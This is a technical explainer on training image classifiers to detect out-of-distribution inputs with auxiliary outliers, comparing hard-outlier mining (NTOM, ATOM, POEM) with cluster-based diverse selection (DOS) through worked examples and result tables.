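# Diversity-driven selection and augmentation of auxiliary outliers for novelty detection

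## Training a classifier to recognise unfamiliar inputs with auxiliary outliers

Novelty detection, which the machine-learning literature mostly calls out-of-distribution detection, is the task of recognising that an input belongs to none of the classes a classifier has learned. An image classifier trained on ten kinds of animal and vehicle will assign a photograph of a house number to one of those ten classes, often with high confidence. A detector lets the system abstain instead and pass the input to a person or a more cautious procedure.

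In-distribution (ID) data are inputs from the classes that the classifier learned to label. Out-of-distribution (OOD) data, or novelties, are test inputs that belong to none of those classes. Near novelties closely resemble the known classes, such as a pickup truck when the classifier knows only cars and lorries, and far novelties clearly differ from them.

One way to build a detector is to train the classifier on a large collection of examples from outside its classes and penalise it for making confident predictions about them. These examples are called auxiliary outliers, and the full collection is called the pool. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018) named this approach outlier exposure (OE) in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*. Later researchers have mostly disagreed about which outliers to use. Some train on the ones that are hardest for the classifier, some on a more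 varied selection, and others alter the outliers to make new ones.

### Why a classifier can be confident about anything

A classifier with $K$ classes computes $K$ numbers for an input $x$, the logits $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities:

$$p_k(x) = \frac{e^{f_k(x)}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K} e^{f_j(x)}}$$

These probabilities sum to one whatever $x$ is, so none is left over for "none of these". Because the exponential grows so fast, a modest lead in the logits becomes near-certainty. With ten classes, a logit that exceeds each of the other nine by 5 gets a probability of 94%. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found an average confidence of 91%.

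A theorem in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) partly explains why classifiers can be confident on unfamiliar inputs. It covers networks built from ReLUs, units that output zero for negative inputs and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions and computes a linear function on each. An input moved away from the origin in almost any fixed direction eventually enters a region that it never leaves. There the logits change at constant but different rates, so the gap between the largest and the rest grows without limit and the softmax probability of one class tends to 1. The theorem requires an unbounded input space, so it does not apply directly to images, whose pixel values lie between 0 and 1.

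### Scores and thresholds

The system decides whether to abstain by comparing a score $S(x)$, which tends to be higher for familiar inputs, with a threshold $\tau$. It accepts $x$ as familiar if $S(x) \ge \tau$ and abstains otherwise. Practitioners usually set $\tau$ so that the system accepts 95% of ID data, using ID data alone because they have no sample of the novel inputs it will encounter.

The oldest of the standard scores is the maximum softmax probability (MSP), $S_{\text{MSP}}(x) = \max_k p_k(x)$. It can be useful even when the network is confident on unfamiliar inputs, because a score only has to rank familiar inputs above unfamiliar ones. In the noise experiment, the network gave the noise high confidence, but a randomly chosen real digit still scored higher than a randomly chosen noise image about 90% of the time.

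The energy score keeps some information that softmax throws away. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, define the energy of an input as

$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{f_k(x)/T}$$

and use $-E(x)$ as the score, with the temperature $T$ set to 1. Consider two inputs with logits (9, 2, 1) and (4, −3, −4). The second set is the first with 5 subtracted throughout, so both inputs have an MSP of 0.999. Their negative energies are about 9 and 4. Liu and colleagues show a real pair of this kind: a familiar image and a house number with softmax confidences of 1.0 and 0.99 but negative energies of 11.19 and 7.11.

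Liu and colleagues argue that energy, which reflects the overall size of the logits, can indicate whether an input is familiar because it tracks the probability density of the training data. The ordinary classification loss does not force it to, because adding the same function of $x$ to every logit can change the energy while leaving the probabilities, and so the loss, unchanged. The theorem above also applies to energy, because the negative energy grows without limit wherever the largest logit does. The case for using the score on an ordinarily trained network is therefore empirical. The results are fairly good on average, but for a CIFAR-10 classifier, energy did worse than MSP at ranking images of textures. *Predictive Sample Assignment for Semantically Coherent Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) describes the score as widely used and lists variants for images with several labels and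 for graph networks.

### FPR95 and AUROC

Nearly every result in this field comes as one of two numbers. FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts as familiar when the threshold accepts 95% of ID inputs. Lower is better. Take twenty invented ID scores:

0.99, 0.98, 0.98, 0.97, 0.97, 0.96, 0.95, 0.95, 0.94, 0.93, 0.92, 0.91, 0.90, 0.88, 0.86, 0.84, 0.80, 0.75, 0.62, 0.41

and ten OOD scores:

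0.89, 0.78, 0.70, 0.65, 0.60, 0.55, 0.48, 0.40, 0.35, 0.30

Accepting 95% of the ID inputs means accepting nineteen of the twenty, which puts the threshold at 0.62. Four of the ten OOD scores reach it (0.89, 0.78, 0.70 and 0.65), so FPR95 is 40%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a random ID input scores higher than a random OOD input. It can be calculated without choosing a threshold. Here the ID input scores higher in 183 of the 200 pairs, so AUROC is 91.5%, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

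The two measures can respond quite differently to the same change. If the single ID score of 0.62 is raised to 0.72, the threshold rises with it and only two OOD inputs get through. FPR95 halves to 20%, while AUROC rises only slightly, to 92.5%. Because FPR95 depends heavily on a few low-scoring ID inputs, a dramatic improvement in it may reflect changes to only those few scores.

FPR95 can have a different meaning in older papers. Hendrycks and colleagues treat outliers as the positive class, so their FPR95 is the share of familiar inputs wrongly flagged when the detector catches 95% of the anomalies. Later papers reverse this, and the definition above follows them. AUROC is the same under both conventions.

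### The outlier exposure objective

Outlier exposure adds one term to the usual training loss:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big] + \lambda\, \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\ell_{\text{out}}(x')\big]$$

The first part teaches the classifier to label ID data. The second averages a penalty $\ell_{\text{out}}$ over auxiliary outliers, and $\lambda$ sets its weight. For images, Hendrycks and colleagues used $\lambda = 0.5$, which they chose on separate validation outliers so that the test novelties stayed unknown. They started with trained classifiers and trained them for ten more passes through the data. Average AUROC rose from 89.3% to 97.8% on CIFAR-10 and from 73.1% to 87.9% on CIFAR-100, two standard collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. The outliers did not have to look like the test novelties. For example, training on photographs of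 ordinary scenes and objects made a house-number classifier better at rejecting emojis.

Three penalties recur. The original one is the cross-entropy from the uniform distribution to the classifier's prediction:

$$\ell_{\text{unif}}(x) = -\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \log p_k(x)$$

The penalty is smallest, at $\log K$, when all classes are equally probable. With ten classes, the minimum is 2.30, while a prediction of 91% for one class and 1% for each of the others gives 4.15. The logarithm is essential, but *Diversified Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection via Informative Extrapolation* (Zhu, Yu and colleagues, 2023) omits it, printing the penalty as $-\sum_k p_k(x)/K$. Since the probabilities sum to one, that expression equals $-1/K$ for every input, so a classifier could learn nothing from it. The omission is evidently a slip, because the same sentence describes the loss as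 the Kullback–Leibler divergence to the uniform distribution, which differs from the correct formula only by a constant.

The energy margin loss pushes the energies of known data and outliers apart. It has a part for each:

$$L_{\text{energy}} = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim D_{\text{in}}}\big[\max(0, E(x) - m_{\text{in}})^2\big] + \mathbb{E}_{x'\sim D_{\text{aux}}}\big[\max(0, m_{\text{out}} - E(x'))^2\big]$$

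Here the weighted term acts on ID data too, so the network can no longer freely shift all the logits at once. Liu and colleagues found that the best margins for CIFAR-10 were $m_{\text{in}} = -23$ and $m_{\text{out}} = -5$. (Their main text swaps the two search ranges; their appendix has these values.) An outlier with energy −9 then receives a penalty of $(-5+9)^2 = 16$, and one with energy −3 receives none. With this loss, average FPR95 on CIFAR-10 was 3.3%, against 8.5% for the uniform penalty on the same outliers. On CIFAR-100 it was 47.6% against 58.1%.

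The third penalty changes the classifier itself. Chen, Li and colleagues (2020), in *ATOM*, give the network an extra output, a $(K+1)$th class that means "none of the above", and train it to put outliers there:

$$\ell_{\text{abs}}(x) = -\log p_{K+1}(x)$$

Later authors call this the absent-category loss. The familiarity score is $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$, and accepted inputs are given the most probable label among the original $K$ classes. Hendrycks and colleagues found a reject class less competitive than the uniform penalty, but that has not held in every experiment. In *DOS*, a paper on sampling diverse outliers, Jiang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) trained CIFAR-100 classifiers using outliers drawn at random from a pool of 300,000 web images. FPR95 was 47.1% with the uniform penalty, 39.9% with the absent-category loss and 37.7% with the energy loss. The energy loss also had the lowest ordinary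 accuracy, at 68.7%, compared with 74.4% for the uniform penalty and 75.1% for the absent-category loss.

That comparison paired each penalty with its own score, so the gaps in results reflect the penalty and score together. The gaps are still large, and the choice of outliers did not cause them. When a paper changes both its selection rule and its penalty, we therefore cannot attribute the whole gain to selection.

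### The pools

A handful of image collections supply most of the outliers:

- 80 Million Tiny Images is a set of 32×32 images from web searches, and its creators have withdrawn it.
- TI-300K is a random subset of 300,000 of those images, which researchers adopted after the withdrawal.
- Tiny-ImageNet has 100,000 training images, at 64×64, from 200 classes of the labelled photograph collection ImageNet.
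- ImageNet-RC is a version of ImageNet that researchers have shrunk to the size of CIFAR images.
- Held-out ImageNet classes are those that the classifier does not learn: Jiang and colleagues took 10 of the 1,000 standard classes as known and used the other 990 as the pool.

The withdrawal of 80 Million Tiny Images makes some published results difficult to repeat. VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set* reported that its creators, at MIT and New York University, took it offline in mid-2020 after racist and sexist labels were found in it, and asked researchers to delete their copies. Biometric Update's *MIT AI training dataset pulled down for racist, sexist, vulgar labels* quotes their statement that it would not return. Some later papers still used it, including *Learning to Augment Distributions for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wang, Fang and colleagues, 2023).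 Results from different outlier pools are hard to compare because the choice of pool can change which method performs best.

Test novelties come from other collections. Common ones are SVHN (house numbers), Textures, Places365 and LSUN (scenes), and iSUN (natural scenes again).

### The coverage problem

Nobody knows in advance which novelties a classifier will meet, so developers train it on auxiliary outliers as a stand-in. The coverage of these outliers is the share they represent of the region where unseen novelties fall. Zhu and colleagues object that earlier methods assume a pool of outliers large and representative enough to cover the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar inputs, and that such a pool is impractical to collect. Wang and colleagues prove a guarantee for performance on real novelties that weakens as the distance between the auxiliary distribution and the real one grows.

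A bigger pool helps only up to a point, because training cannot use all of it. At a common ratio of two outliers for each known image, ten passes through CIFAR's 50,000 training images use one million outliers, a little over 1% of 80 Million Tiny Images. The outliers that are used also contribute unequally. For the uniform penalty, the gradient with respect to the $k$th logit is $p_k(x) - 1/K$, which is zero when the prediction is uniform. The energy penalty on an outlier is exactly zero beyond its margin, and the gradient of the absent-category loss fades as $p_{K+1}(x)$ approaches 1. An outlier that the classifier already rejects therefore takes up a place in the batch but adds almost nothing to training. Chen and colleagues argue that most randomly drawn outliers are of this kind.

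Selection methods fill each training batch with unaltered images from the auxiliary pool. They are easy to reason about because every outlier is a real image, but they cannot represent anything the pool lacks. Transformation methods create new outliers by changing the pixels of existing ones or the features that the network computes from them. They can produce outliers unlike any in the pool, but they also carry risks that selection does not. For example, a new outlier may be so close to a known class that the classifier is penalised for classifying it correctly.

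Several transformations start from mixup, which Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, devised for ordinary classification with no outliers involved. Take two training examples $(x_i, y_i)$ and $(x_j, y_j)$, where $y$ is a vector with a 1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, and blend both the inputs and the labels:

$$\tilde{x} = w x_i + (1-w) x_j, \qquad \tilde{y} = w y_i + (1-w) y_j, \qquad w \sim \text{Beta}(\alpha, \alpha)$$

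With $w = 0.7$, an image of a cat and an image of a lorry are overlaid, and the classifier should label the result 70% cat and 30% lorry. The weight is drawn from a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1 and whose shape is controlled by $\alpha$. At $\alpha = 1$ every weight is equally likely. As $\alpha$ shrinks towards 0, the weights concentrate near 0 and 1, so nearly every blend is almost one of the originals. Large values of $\alpha$ make even mixtures more likely. On the full ImageNet classification task, Zhang and colleagues improved performance with $\alpha$ between 0.1 and 0.4, and found that large values caused underfitting.

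### Informative and diverse outliers

An informative, or hard, outlier is one that the current model scores as though it were familiar. It lies near the decision boundary, on the wrong side or barely on the right one. Informativeness is a property of an individual outlier at a particular point in training, since the network may mistake an outlier for a familiar input now but recognise it as unfamiliar after the next update.

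Diversity is how widely a set of outliers is spread. Papers measure this spread in different ways, which matters when testing whether diversity helps. A set can be diverse without being informative, and vice versa. Suppose the known classes include cats and lorries. Sixty-four photographs of lynxes would probably all be informative, but they would give the classifier no practice on vans. Sixty-four images of unrelated subjects would be diverse, but the classifier might already reject all of them.

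In an early experiment, Hendrycks and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 classifiers with outliers from different numbers of CIFAR-100 classes. They measured the area under the precision–recall curve, a metric related to AUROC that takes account of how rare the anomalies are. It was 78.5% with 10 classes, 85.1% with 30 and 85.3% with 50, and adding more classes barely helped. They took this as a sign that the variety of the outliers matters as well as their number. This is plausible, but each CIFAR-100 class has 500 training images, so unless they equalised the totals, more classes also meant more images.

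In a separate experiment, giving difficult outliers more weight in training improved detection of the hardest anomalies but slightly worsened detection of inputs such as pure noise, which look nothing like a photograph.

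## The case for choosing the most informative outliers

A classifier soon learns to reject most randomly drawn outliers, so it has little more to learn from them. Chen and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 classifier with a reject class for 100 epochs (passes through the training data), drawing outliers at random from 80 Million Tiny Images. At epoch 30, they scored 400,000 images from this pool. Most already had a reject-class probability close to 1, and the share that did grew as training continued.

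Drawing more random outliers barely helps. In *POEM*, Ming, Fan and Li (2022) tripled the number used to train a CIFAR-100 classifier. FPR95 fell from 19.25% to 19.19% and AUROC rose from 96.7% to 97.2%, while training time rose from 5.0 to 8.9 hours.

The argument for hard outliers is that only outliers close to the known classes rule out loose boundaries, since distant ones are compatible with both loose and tight boundaries. If a classifier whose only known class is cats rejects a lynx, it should then also reject a teapot. This assumes that familiarity keeps falling with distance from the known data. It often does, but the theorem about ReLU networks described earlier shows that confidence can rise again far away.

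### Sorting the pool

Chen and colleagues turned the idea into a rule that they apply afresh in every epoch:

1. Draw $N = 400{,}000$ candidates at random from the pool.
2. Run the current classifier on each one and record its reject-class probability, $p_{K+1}(x)$.
3. Sort the candidates from lowest to highest, so that the images the classifier takes for familiar come first.
4. Skip the first $qN$ candidates and keep the next $n = 100{,}000$.
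5. Train for one epoch on the known data and these outliers, using the absent-category loss.

They call this NTOM, for natural training with outlier mining. ATOM adds adversarial perturbations to half of each batch. These are small pixel changes that make an outlier look more familiar. Later authors call the selection rule greedy because it relies entirely on the current model's ranking.

With $q = 0$, the rule keeps the hardest quarter of the candidates. But Chen and colleagues chose $q$ on separate validation images, and with Tiny Images as the pool they settled on 0.125 for CIFAR-10 and 0.5 for CIFAR-100. At 0.5, the rule discards the harder half and keeps the next-hardest quarter, which is easier than average for the classifier. They attribute these higher values to near-duplicates of CIFAR images in Tiny Images, which look familiar to the classifier because they closely match known images.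 With ImageNet-RC, which has far fewer near-duplicates, $q = 0$ worked best on every known dataset they tried.

The headline result from this 2020 paper, with 80 Million Tiny Images as the pool, is for CIFAR-100. ATOM reached an average FPR95 of 32.3%, against 51.5% for the same adversarial training on random outliers. NTOM reached 36.9%, but the paper has no random-outlier run with NTOM's exact loss to set beside it. Chen and colleagues also varied $q$, which gives a better idea of where the gain comes from:

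| Outliers used by ATOM | FPR95, CIFAR-10 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.65% | 51.50% |
| Hardest quarter ($q = 0$) | 2.24% | 44.38% |
| $q = 0.125$ | 1.69% | 26.91% |
| $q = 0.25$ | 2.34% | 32.43% |
| $q = 0.5$ | 4.03% | 32.30% |
| Easiest quarter ($q = 0.75$) | 5.35% | 38.56% |

On CIFAR-10, fairly hard outliers beat random ones and easy outliers do worse, which fits the argument well. The CIFAR-100 results don't fit it, because the easiest quarter beat random selection by 13 points and the hardest quarter was the worst of the five slices. One likely reason is that random draws include near-duplicates, which train the classifier to reject things it should recognise, so any slice without them does better. If so, part of ATOM's advantage on CIFAR-100 comes from removing near-duplicates from the pool. This cannot fully explain the results, because the hardest quarter should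 contain the most near-duplicates and it still beat random selection.

### Choosing a subset once

Greedy selection has to score hundreds of thousands of images in every epoch. In *Background Data Resampling for Outlier-Aware Classification*, Li and Vasconcelos (2020) instead choose a small set of outliers once and reuse it. They give each of the 1.28 million images in their ImageNet pool a weight, then alternate between two steps. The first updates the classifier to lower its loss on the known data and the weighted outliers. The second changes the weights to raise the outlier loss, which shifts weight towards images that the classifier still labels confidently. At the end, they keep each image with a probability proportional to its weight, capped at 1.

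In their experience, the procedure stalled within a few iterations when both steps lowered the loss. The weights would settle on outliers that the classifier already rejects, so training would no longer change the classifier.

For CIFAR-100, training on the selected tenth of the pool gave an FPR95 of 6.4%, compared with 11.1% for a random tenth and 8.5% for the whole pool. The selected tenth did better than the whole pool, which strongly supports the view that easy outliers crowd out useful ones. These figures follow the older convention for FPR95 and cannot be compared with ATOM's.

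Some of the "hard" outliers selected also belong to classes the classifier should recognise. For CIFAR-10, which has classes for cats, aeroplanes and cars, the ImageNet classes that gained most included tabby cats, Egyptian cats, airliners and convertibles. The method therefore penalises the classifier for recognising them correctly, although Li and Vasconcelos report that ordinary accuracy falls by only about 1%.

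### Sampling a model before choosing

A greedy rule treats the current model's scores as correct. *A Tutorial on Thompson Sampling* (2017) gives the standard objection that an option that looks slightly worse but is highly uncertain may be the best, and a greedy learner is unlikely ever to try it. Thompson sampling, which dates from 1933, avoids this by keeping a probability distribution over models given the data so far, called the posterior. The learner draws one model at random from the posterior and acts as though it were true. When the posterior is wide, successive draws lead to different choices. *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that exploration therefore needs no separate rule.

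POEM, short for posterior sampling-based outlier mining, applies this to the choice of outliers. Ming and colleagues add a second output to the network, a single logit $w^\top\phi(x)$ that estimates whether $x$ is an outlier. Here $\phi(x)$ is the vector of features from the network's last layer before the classifier, and $w$ is a vector of weights. Positive values mean "outlier", negative values mean "known", and zero is the boundary. They fit $w$ by Bayesian linear regression, with a target of 3 for every outlier and −3 for every known image (probabilities of 0.95 and 0.05). The posterior then has an exact formula:

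$$w \sim \mathcal{N}\big(\sigma^{-2}A^{-1}\Phi y,\; A^{-1}\big), \qquad A = \sigma^{-2}\Phi\Phi^\top + \Sigma^{-1}$$

The columns of $\Phi$ are the features of recent training examples, $y$ holds their targets, $\sigma^2$ is the assumed noise in the targets, and $\Sigma$ is the covariance of $w$ before any data arrive. The variance $\phi(x)^\top A^{-1}\phi(x)$ measures the uncertainty about an image's logit. It is small when many stored examples have similar features and larger when few do.

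At the start of each epoch, Ming and colleagues draw $w$ once. They score 400,000 candidates by $-|w^\top\phi(x)|$, keep the 50,000 with the highest scores, and train the network with the energy margin loss. They then add the new features to a queue that covers the last four epochs and recompute the posterior for the next draw.

Suppose the pool contains lynxes and vans. The posterior for the lynxes' logit has a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1, while the posterior for the vans' logit has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. A rule that uses only the means always prefers the lynxes, because their mean is closer to zero. If the two logits vary independently, the vans' logit is closer to zero in about a quarter of the draws. In those epochs, the network trains on vans, which reduces the uncertainty about them.

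POEM also differs from NTOM in what it counts as informative. With $q = 0$, NTOM ranks first the outliers that the classifier most confidently mistakes for known data. POEM scores these outliers as low as those the classifier confidently rejects, because both lie far from zero. This may partly protect POEM from near-duplicates.

In 2022, POEM achieved an FPR95 of 15.1% on CIFAR-100 with ImageNet-RC as the outlier pool, against 19.3% for random outliers with the same energy loss. NTOM scored 20.0% in the same experiments, no better than random selection. When Ming and colleagues gave POEM the same loss and score as NTOM, it reached 17.1%, so the choice of outliers accounts for about three of the five percentage points separating the two methods. POEM took 10.3 hours to train, about twice as long as the energy loss with random outliers.

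### The argument from two Gaussians

Ming and colleagues back the preference for boundary outliers with a theorem about a much simpler problem. The features of known inputs follow a Gaussian distribution centred on a vector $\mu$, and the features of outliers follow one of the same width centred on $-\mu$. Let the standard deviation in each direction be 1. The log-odds that $x$ is an outlier are then $-2\mu^\top x$, and the ideal boundary is the plane where $\mu^\top x = 0$. The learner takes $n$ examples of each kind, computes half the difference between their averages,

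$$\hat\theta = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(\bar{x}_{\text{in}} - \bar{x}_{\text{out}}\big),$$

and accepts an input if $\hat\theta^\top x > 0$. Its error rate on either kind is the probability that a standard normal variable exceeds $z = \mu^\top\hat\theta / \lVert\hat\theta\rVert$, so a larger $z$ is better.

Now suppose that the selected outliers lie near the boundary, with log-odds whose absolute values average at most $\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon \le 1$. Writing $m$ for the length of $\mu$ and $d$ for the number of features, the theorem gives, with high probability,

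$$z \;\ge\; \frac{m^2 - m^{3/2} - \varepsilon/2}{2\sqrt{(d+1)/n + m^2}}$$

Outliers closer to the boundary lower $\varepsilon$, which raises the guaranteed $z$ and lowers the bound on the error without more data. With $m = 4$, $d = 1000$ and $n = 100$, reducing $\varepsilon$ from 1 to 0 lowers the bound modestly, from 23.1% to 21.6%. Zhu and colleagues later adapted the theorem to outliers they create themselves.

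The theorem requires the two Gaussians to be far apart relative to their width, and it covers only a learner that compares averages. Its most important assumption here is that one Gaussian represents all outliers. Every outlier then comes from the same cloud on the same side of the known data, with no separate regions for a selection rule to miss, so the result has no bearing on whether diversity matters. An appendix sketches an extension that lets the test novelties have a somewhat different centre, but they still form one cloud near the training outliers.

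It also doesn't show that boundary outliers are better than random ones, because it doesn't compare them. In this model they are worse. Random outliers average about $-\mu$, while boundary outliers average about zero in the direction of $\mu$, so choosing boundary outliers halves the useful part of $\hat\theta$ and leaves the noise in the other directions unchanged. For large samples, $z$ is roughly $m^2/\sqrt{m^2 + d/2n}$ with random outliers and $m^2/\sqrt{m^2 + 2d/n}$ with boundary ones. In the example above, these values are 3.5 and 2.7, which give error rates of about 0.02% and 0.4%. A network trained by gradient descent does not work by comparing averages, so this calculation is not evidence against POEM in practice, but the evidence for boundary outliers has to come from the experiments.

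Chen and colleagues prove a different result for a model in which the known data form one Gaussian and the detector accepts everything inside a ball. Easy outliers far outnumber the hard, informative ones in their pool, and removing the easy ones reduces the number of known examples the learner needs. But they assume that the informative outliers surround the known data, with at least a minimum density in every direction. This assumption guarantees coverage, so hard outliers are enough in this model.

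### When the hard outliers come from a few regions

Real pools offer no such guarantee, and a rule that ranks outliers by difficulty alone may select only lynxes and other furry animals. Jiang and colleagues grouped a pool into clusters and found that greedy selection took more outliers from some clusters than from others.

Li and Vasconcelos reply that hard selection explores the pool by itself, because once the classifier learns to reject the outliers with the most weight, their loss falls and the weight moves elsewhere. The same should happen in NTOM, which sorts the candidates again in every epoch. But the selection only moves to the outliers that are next hardest to reject, which may be more animals.

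Later papers differ on how close outliers should be to the known data. *BOOD* (2025) generates images near the decision boundaries between known classes, and *Subspace Learning with Outlier Exposure for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Shen, Fang and colleagues, 2026) still lists boundary-aware mining among the main ways to construct outliers. *ARES* (2025) instead generates outliers by moving away from the known data, on the grounds that staying near its edge limits their quality. *Long-Tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection with Refined Separate Class Learning* (2025) keeps the idea of informative outliers but divides them evenly into three groups: those resembling common classes, those resembling rare classes, and those resembling neither in particular.

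POEM's exploration only partly answers the objection. Its draws vary most for images whose features are unlike those in the queue, so it is more likely than a greedy rule to select images from a neglected region. That advantage shrinks as the queue fills with varied examples. The feedback is also weaker than in ordinary Thompson sampling, where each choice is followed by a measure of how good it was. POEM assigns every outlier the same target of 3, plus noise, regardless of how close it is to the boundary.

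The results also vary across test collections. The CIFAR-100 model that Ming and colleagues released classifies 49.9% of cropped LSUN scenes as familiar but none of the resized ones. This is consistent with a gap in coverage, but without the same breakdown for random outliers, we can't tell whether the selection rule caused it. POEM does nothing to diversify the selection within an epoch. It ranks all 400,000 candidates using a single draw of $w$, and the 50,000 it keeps may all be alike.

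## The case for spreading the selection across clusters

A more direct way to keep a batch from filling up with similar outliers is to sort the candidates into groups of similar images and take one from each group. Jiang and colleagues do this in Diverse Outlier Sampling (DOS), presented in 2024. They found a fairly mild imbalance in greedy selection, which took nearly twice as many outliers from one of six clusters in TI-300K as from another. But with so few clusters, a selection rule can still miss whole kinds of image inside one of them.

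### How DOS fills a batch

At each training step the network receives a batch of ID images, 64 in Jiang and colleagues' experiments. DOS chooses the same number of outliers to go with them:

1. Take the next group of candidates from a random draw of the pool.
2. Run the current classifier on each candidate. Record its reject-class probability, $p_{K+1}(x)$, and its feature vector $z(x)$ from the last layer before the outputs.
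3. Divide each feature vector by its length, so that all of them have length 1.
4. Sort the candidates into $k = 64$ clusters with K-means.
5. From each cluster, take the candidate with the highest $1 - p_{K+1}(x)$, which is the one that looks most familiar to the classifier.
6. Train on the ID batch and the 64 chosen outliers with the absent-category loss.

K-means starts from $k$ provisional centres, assigns every point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its points, and repeats until the assignments settle. It looks for the clusters $C_1, \dots, C_k$ that minimise

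$$\sum_{i=1}^{k}\sum_{x\in C_i}\left\lVert \frac{z(x)}{\lVert z(x)\rVert}-\mu_i\right\rVert^2$$

where $\mu_i$ is the centre of cluster $i$. Nobody has to label the pool, and because $k$ equals the batch size there is no number of clusters to tune.

Unlike NTOM, DOS ranks candidates in small groups at every step, because clustering the whole pool would be too slow. CIFAR-100's 50,000 training images make 782 batches, so TI-300K can supply each batch with up to 384 candidates, or about six per cluster.

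Every cluster contributes one outlier, however easy its members are, so some of the batch may be images that the classifier already rejects. This doesn't seem to happen much, since Jiang and colleagues found that the outliers DOS chose were about as hard, by reject-class probability, as those the greedy rule chose. The one-per-cluster limit may also protect against near-duplicates of known images, since at most one from each cluster can enter a batch.

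### Why the features need a common length

K-means compares points by squared distance, which for two feature vectors $a$ and $b$ at an angle $\theta$ is

$$\lVert a-b\rVert^2=\lVert a\rVert^2+\lVert b\rVert^2-2\lVert a\rVert\lVert b\rVert\cos\theta$$

The distance between unnormalized feature vectors mixes direction, which carries more information about the image's content, with length, which tends to grow with the network's confidence. The vectors (1, 0) and (4, 0) point the same way but are 3 apart, while (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at right angles but only about 1.4 apart, so K-means is more likely to group the second pair. Once every vector is scaled to length 1, the squared distance between two vectors at angle $\theta$ is $2-2\cos\theta$, which depends only on direction.

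Jiang and colleagues argue that without this step, long feature vectors dominate the clustering. They lie far from one another, so K-means gives them more of the clusters and groups the short ones together. If the long vectors belong to outliers that the classifier is confident about, the selection becomes more like the greedy one. In their test with CIFAR-100 and TI-300K, normalised features gave better detection than raw features or softmax probabilities. Principal component analysis and whitening, two standard ways of rescaling the raw features, helped less than normalisation.

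### A worked example

In this invented example, the batch has three ID images, so the method needs three outliers from eight candidates, each with two features. The last column is $1-p_{K+1}(x)$, so higher values mean harder outliers.

| Candidate | Features | Angle | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, lynx | (4.0, 0.4) | 6° | 0.90 |
| B, lynx | (3.8, 0.6) | 9° | 0.85 |
| C, lynx | (3.6, 0.3) | 5° | 0.80 |
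| D, lynx | (1.0, 0.1) | 6° | 0.40 |
| E, van | (3.0, 3.0) | 45° | 0.70 |
| F, van | (0.9, 0.8) | 42° | 0.50 |
| G, fabric | (0.3, 1.2) | 76° | 0.30 |
| H, fabric | (0.1, 1.0) | 84° | 0.20 |

Greedy selection takes A, B and C, which are all lynxes. DOS first normalises the features, then clusters them into three groups: the four lynxes, the two vans and the two fabrics. It takes the hardest example from each cluster, which gives A, E and G.

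Raw features would give different clusters. A, B and C would form one, E would be alone in another because its vector is long, and a lynx, a van and both fabrics would form the third because their vectors are all short. The hardest examples from each cluster would be A, E and F, so the classifier would train on two vans and no fabric.

Jiang and colleagues define the diversity of a set $S$ of $n$ outliers as the average distance from each member to its nearest neighbour in the set:

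$$\delta(S)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{x_i\in S}\min_{j\neq i} d(x_i,x_j)$$

With normalised features, this is 0.03 for the greedy choice in the example and 0.58 for DOS. However, DOS does not maximise $\delta$, and the hardest members of two neighbouring clusters can lie close together on either side of the border between them.

Jiang and colleagues compare real selections using the Calinski–Harabasz index rather than $\delta$. The index is the ratio of the spread between clusters to the spread within them, and DOS scores much higher on it than greedy selection. But a few tight, widely separated clumps would also score well, even though their $\delta$ would be close to zero. The index is therefore decent evidence that DOS reaches distinct regions, but weaker evidence that it covers each of them evenly.

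### Random, greedy and diverse selection with the same loss

The most useful comparison in the DOS paper keeps the absent-category loss and varies the selection. The random run goes by the name Share, and NTOM supplies the greedy one. The figures are average FPR95, with AUROC in brackets:

| Known classes and pool | Random (Share) | Greedy (NTOM) | DOS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, TI-300K | 39.9% (92.0%) | 50.2% (89.4%) | 24.4% (95.2%) |
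| CIFAR-100, ImageNet-RC | 7.6% (98.4%) | 8.0% (98.4%) | 3.2% (99.3%) |
| ImageNet-10, other 990 classes | 28.5% (95.8%) | 52.6% (94.6%) | 20.7% (96.8%) |

DOS performs best in all three settings, by margins much larger than its variation between random seeds. Over three runs, the standard deviation of its FPR95 was 1.4 points with TI-300K, 0.15 with ImageNet-RC and 0.8 on ImageNet-10. Its classification accuracy on CIFAR-100 with TI-300K was 75.5%, close to the 75.6% for a classifier trained without outliers.

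Greedy selection does worse than random selection everywhere in the table, though the comparison may be partly unfair to NTOM. Jiang and colleagues ran each rival method with its default parameters, but the number of hard candidates that NTOM should skip varies a great deal between pools. NTOM also uses scores that are up to an epoch old, while DOS uses fresh ones, so the two differ in more than diversity. Neither problem affects random selection, so the gap between DOS and random selection is the safer measure of what DOS adds. Jiang and colleagues also found that detection got worse with fewer clusters.

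The average for TI-300K hides large differences between the test collections:

| Test novelties | Random (Share) | DOS |
|---|---|---|
| House numbers (SVHN) | 27.8% | 13.1% |
| Cropped LSUN scenes | 28.5% | 20.0% |
| Textures | 47.7% | 34.9% |
| Places365 scenes | 54.9% | 59.6% |
| Resized LSUN scenes | 38.1% | 8.2% |
| iSUN scenes | 42.2% | 10.3% |

About two thirds of the average improvement comes from resized LSUN and iSUN, which both contain shrunken scene photographs. Across the other four collections, FPR95 falls from 39.7% to 31.9%.

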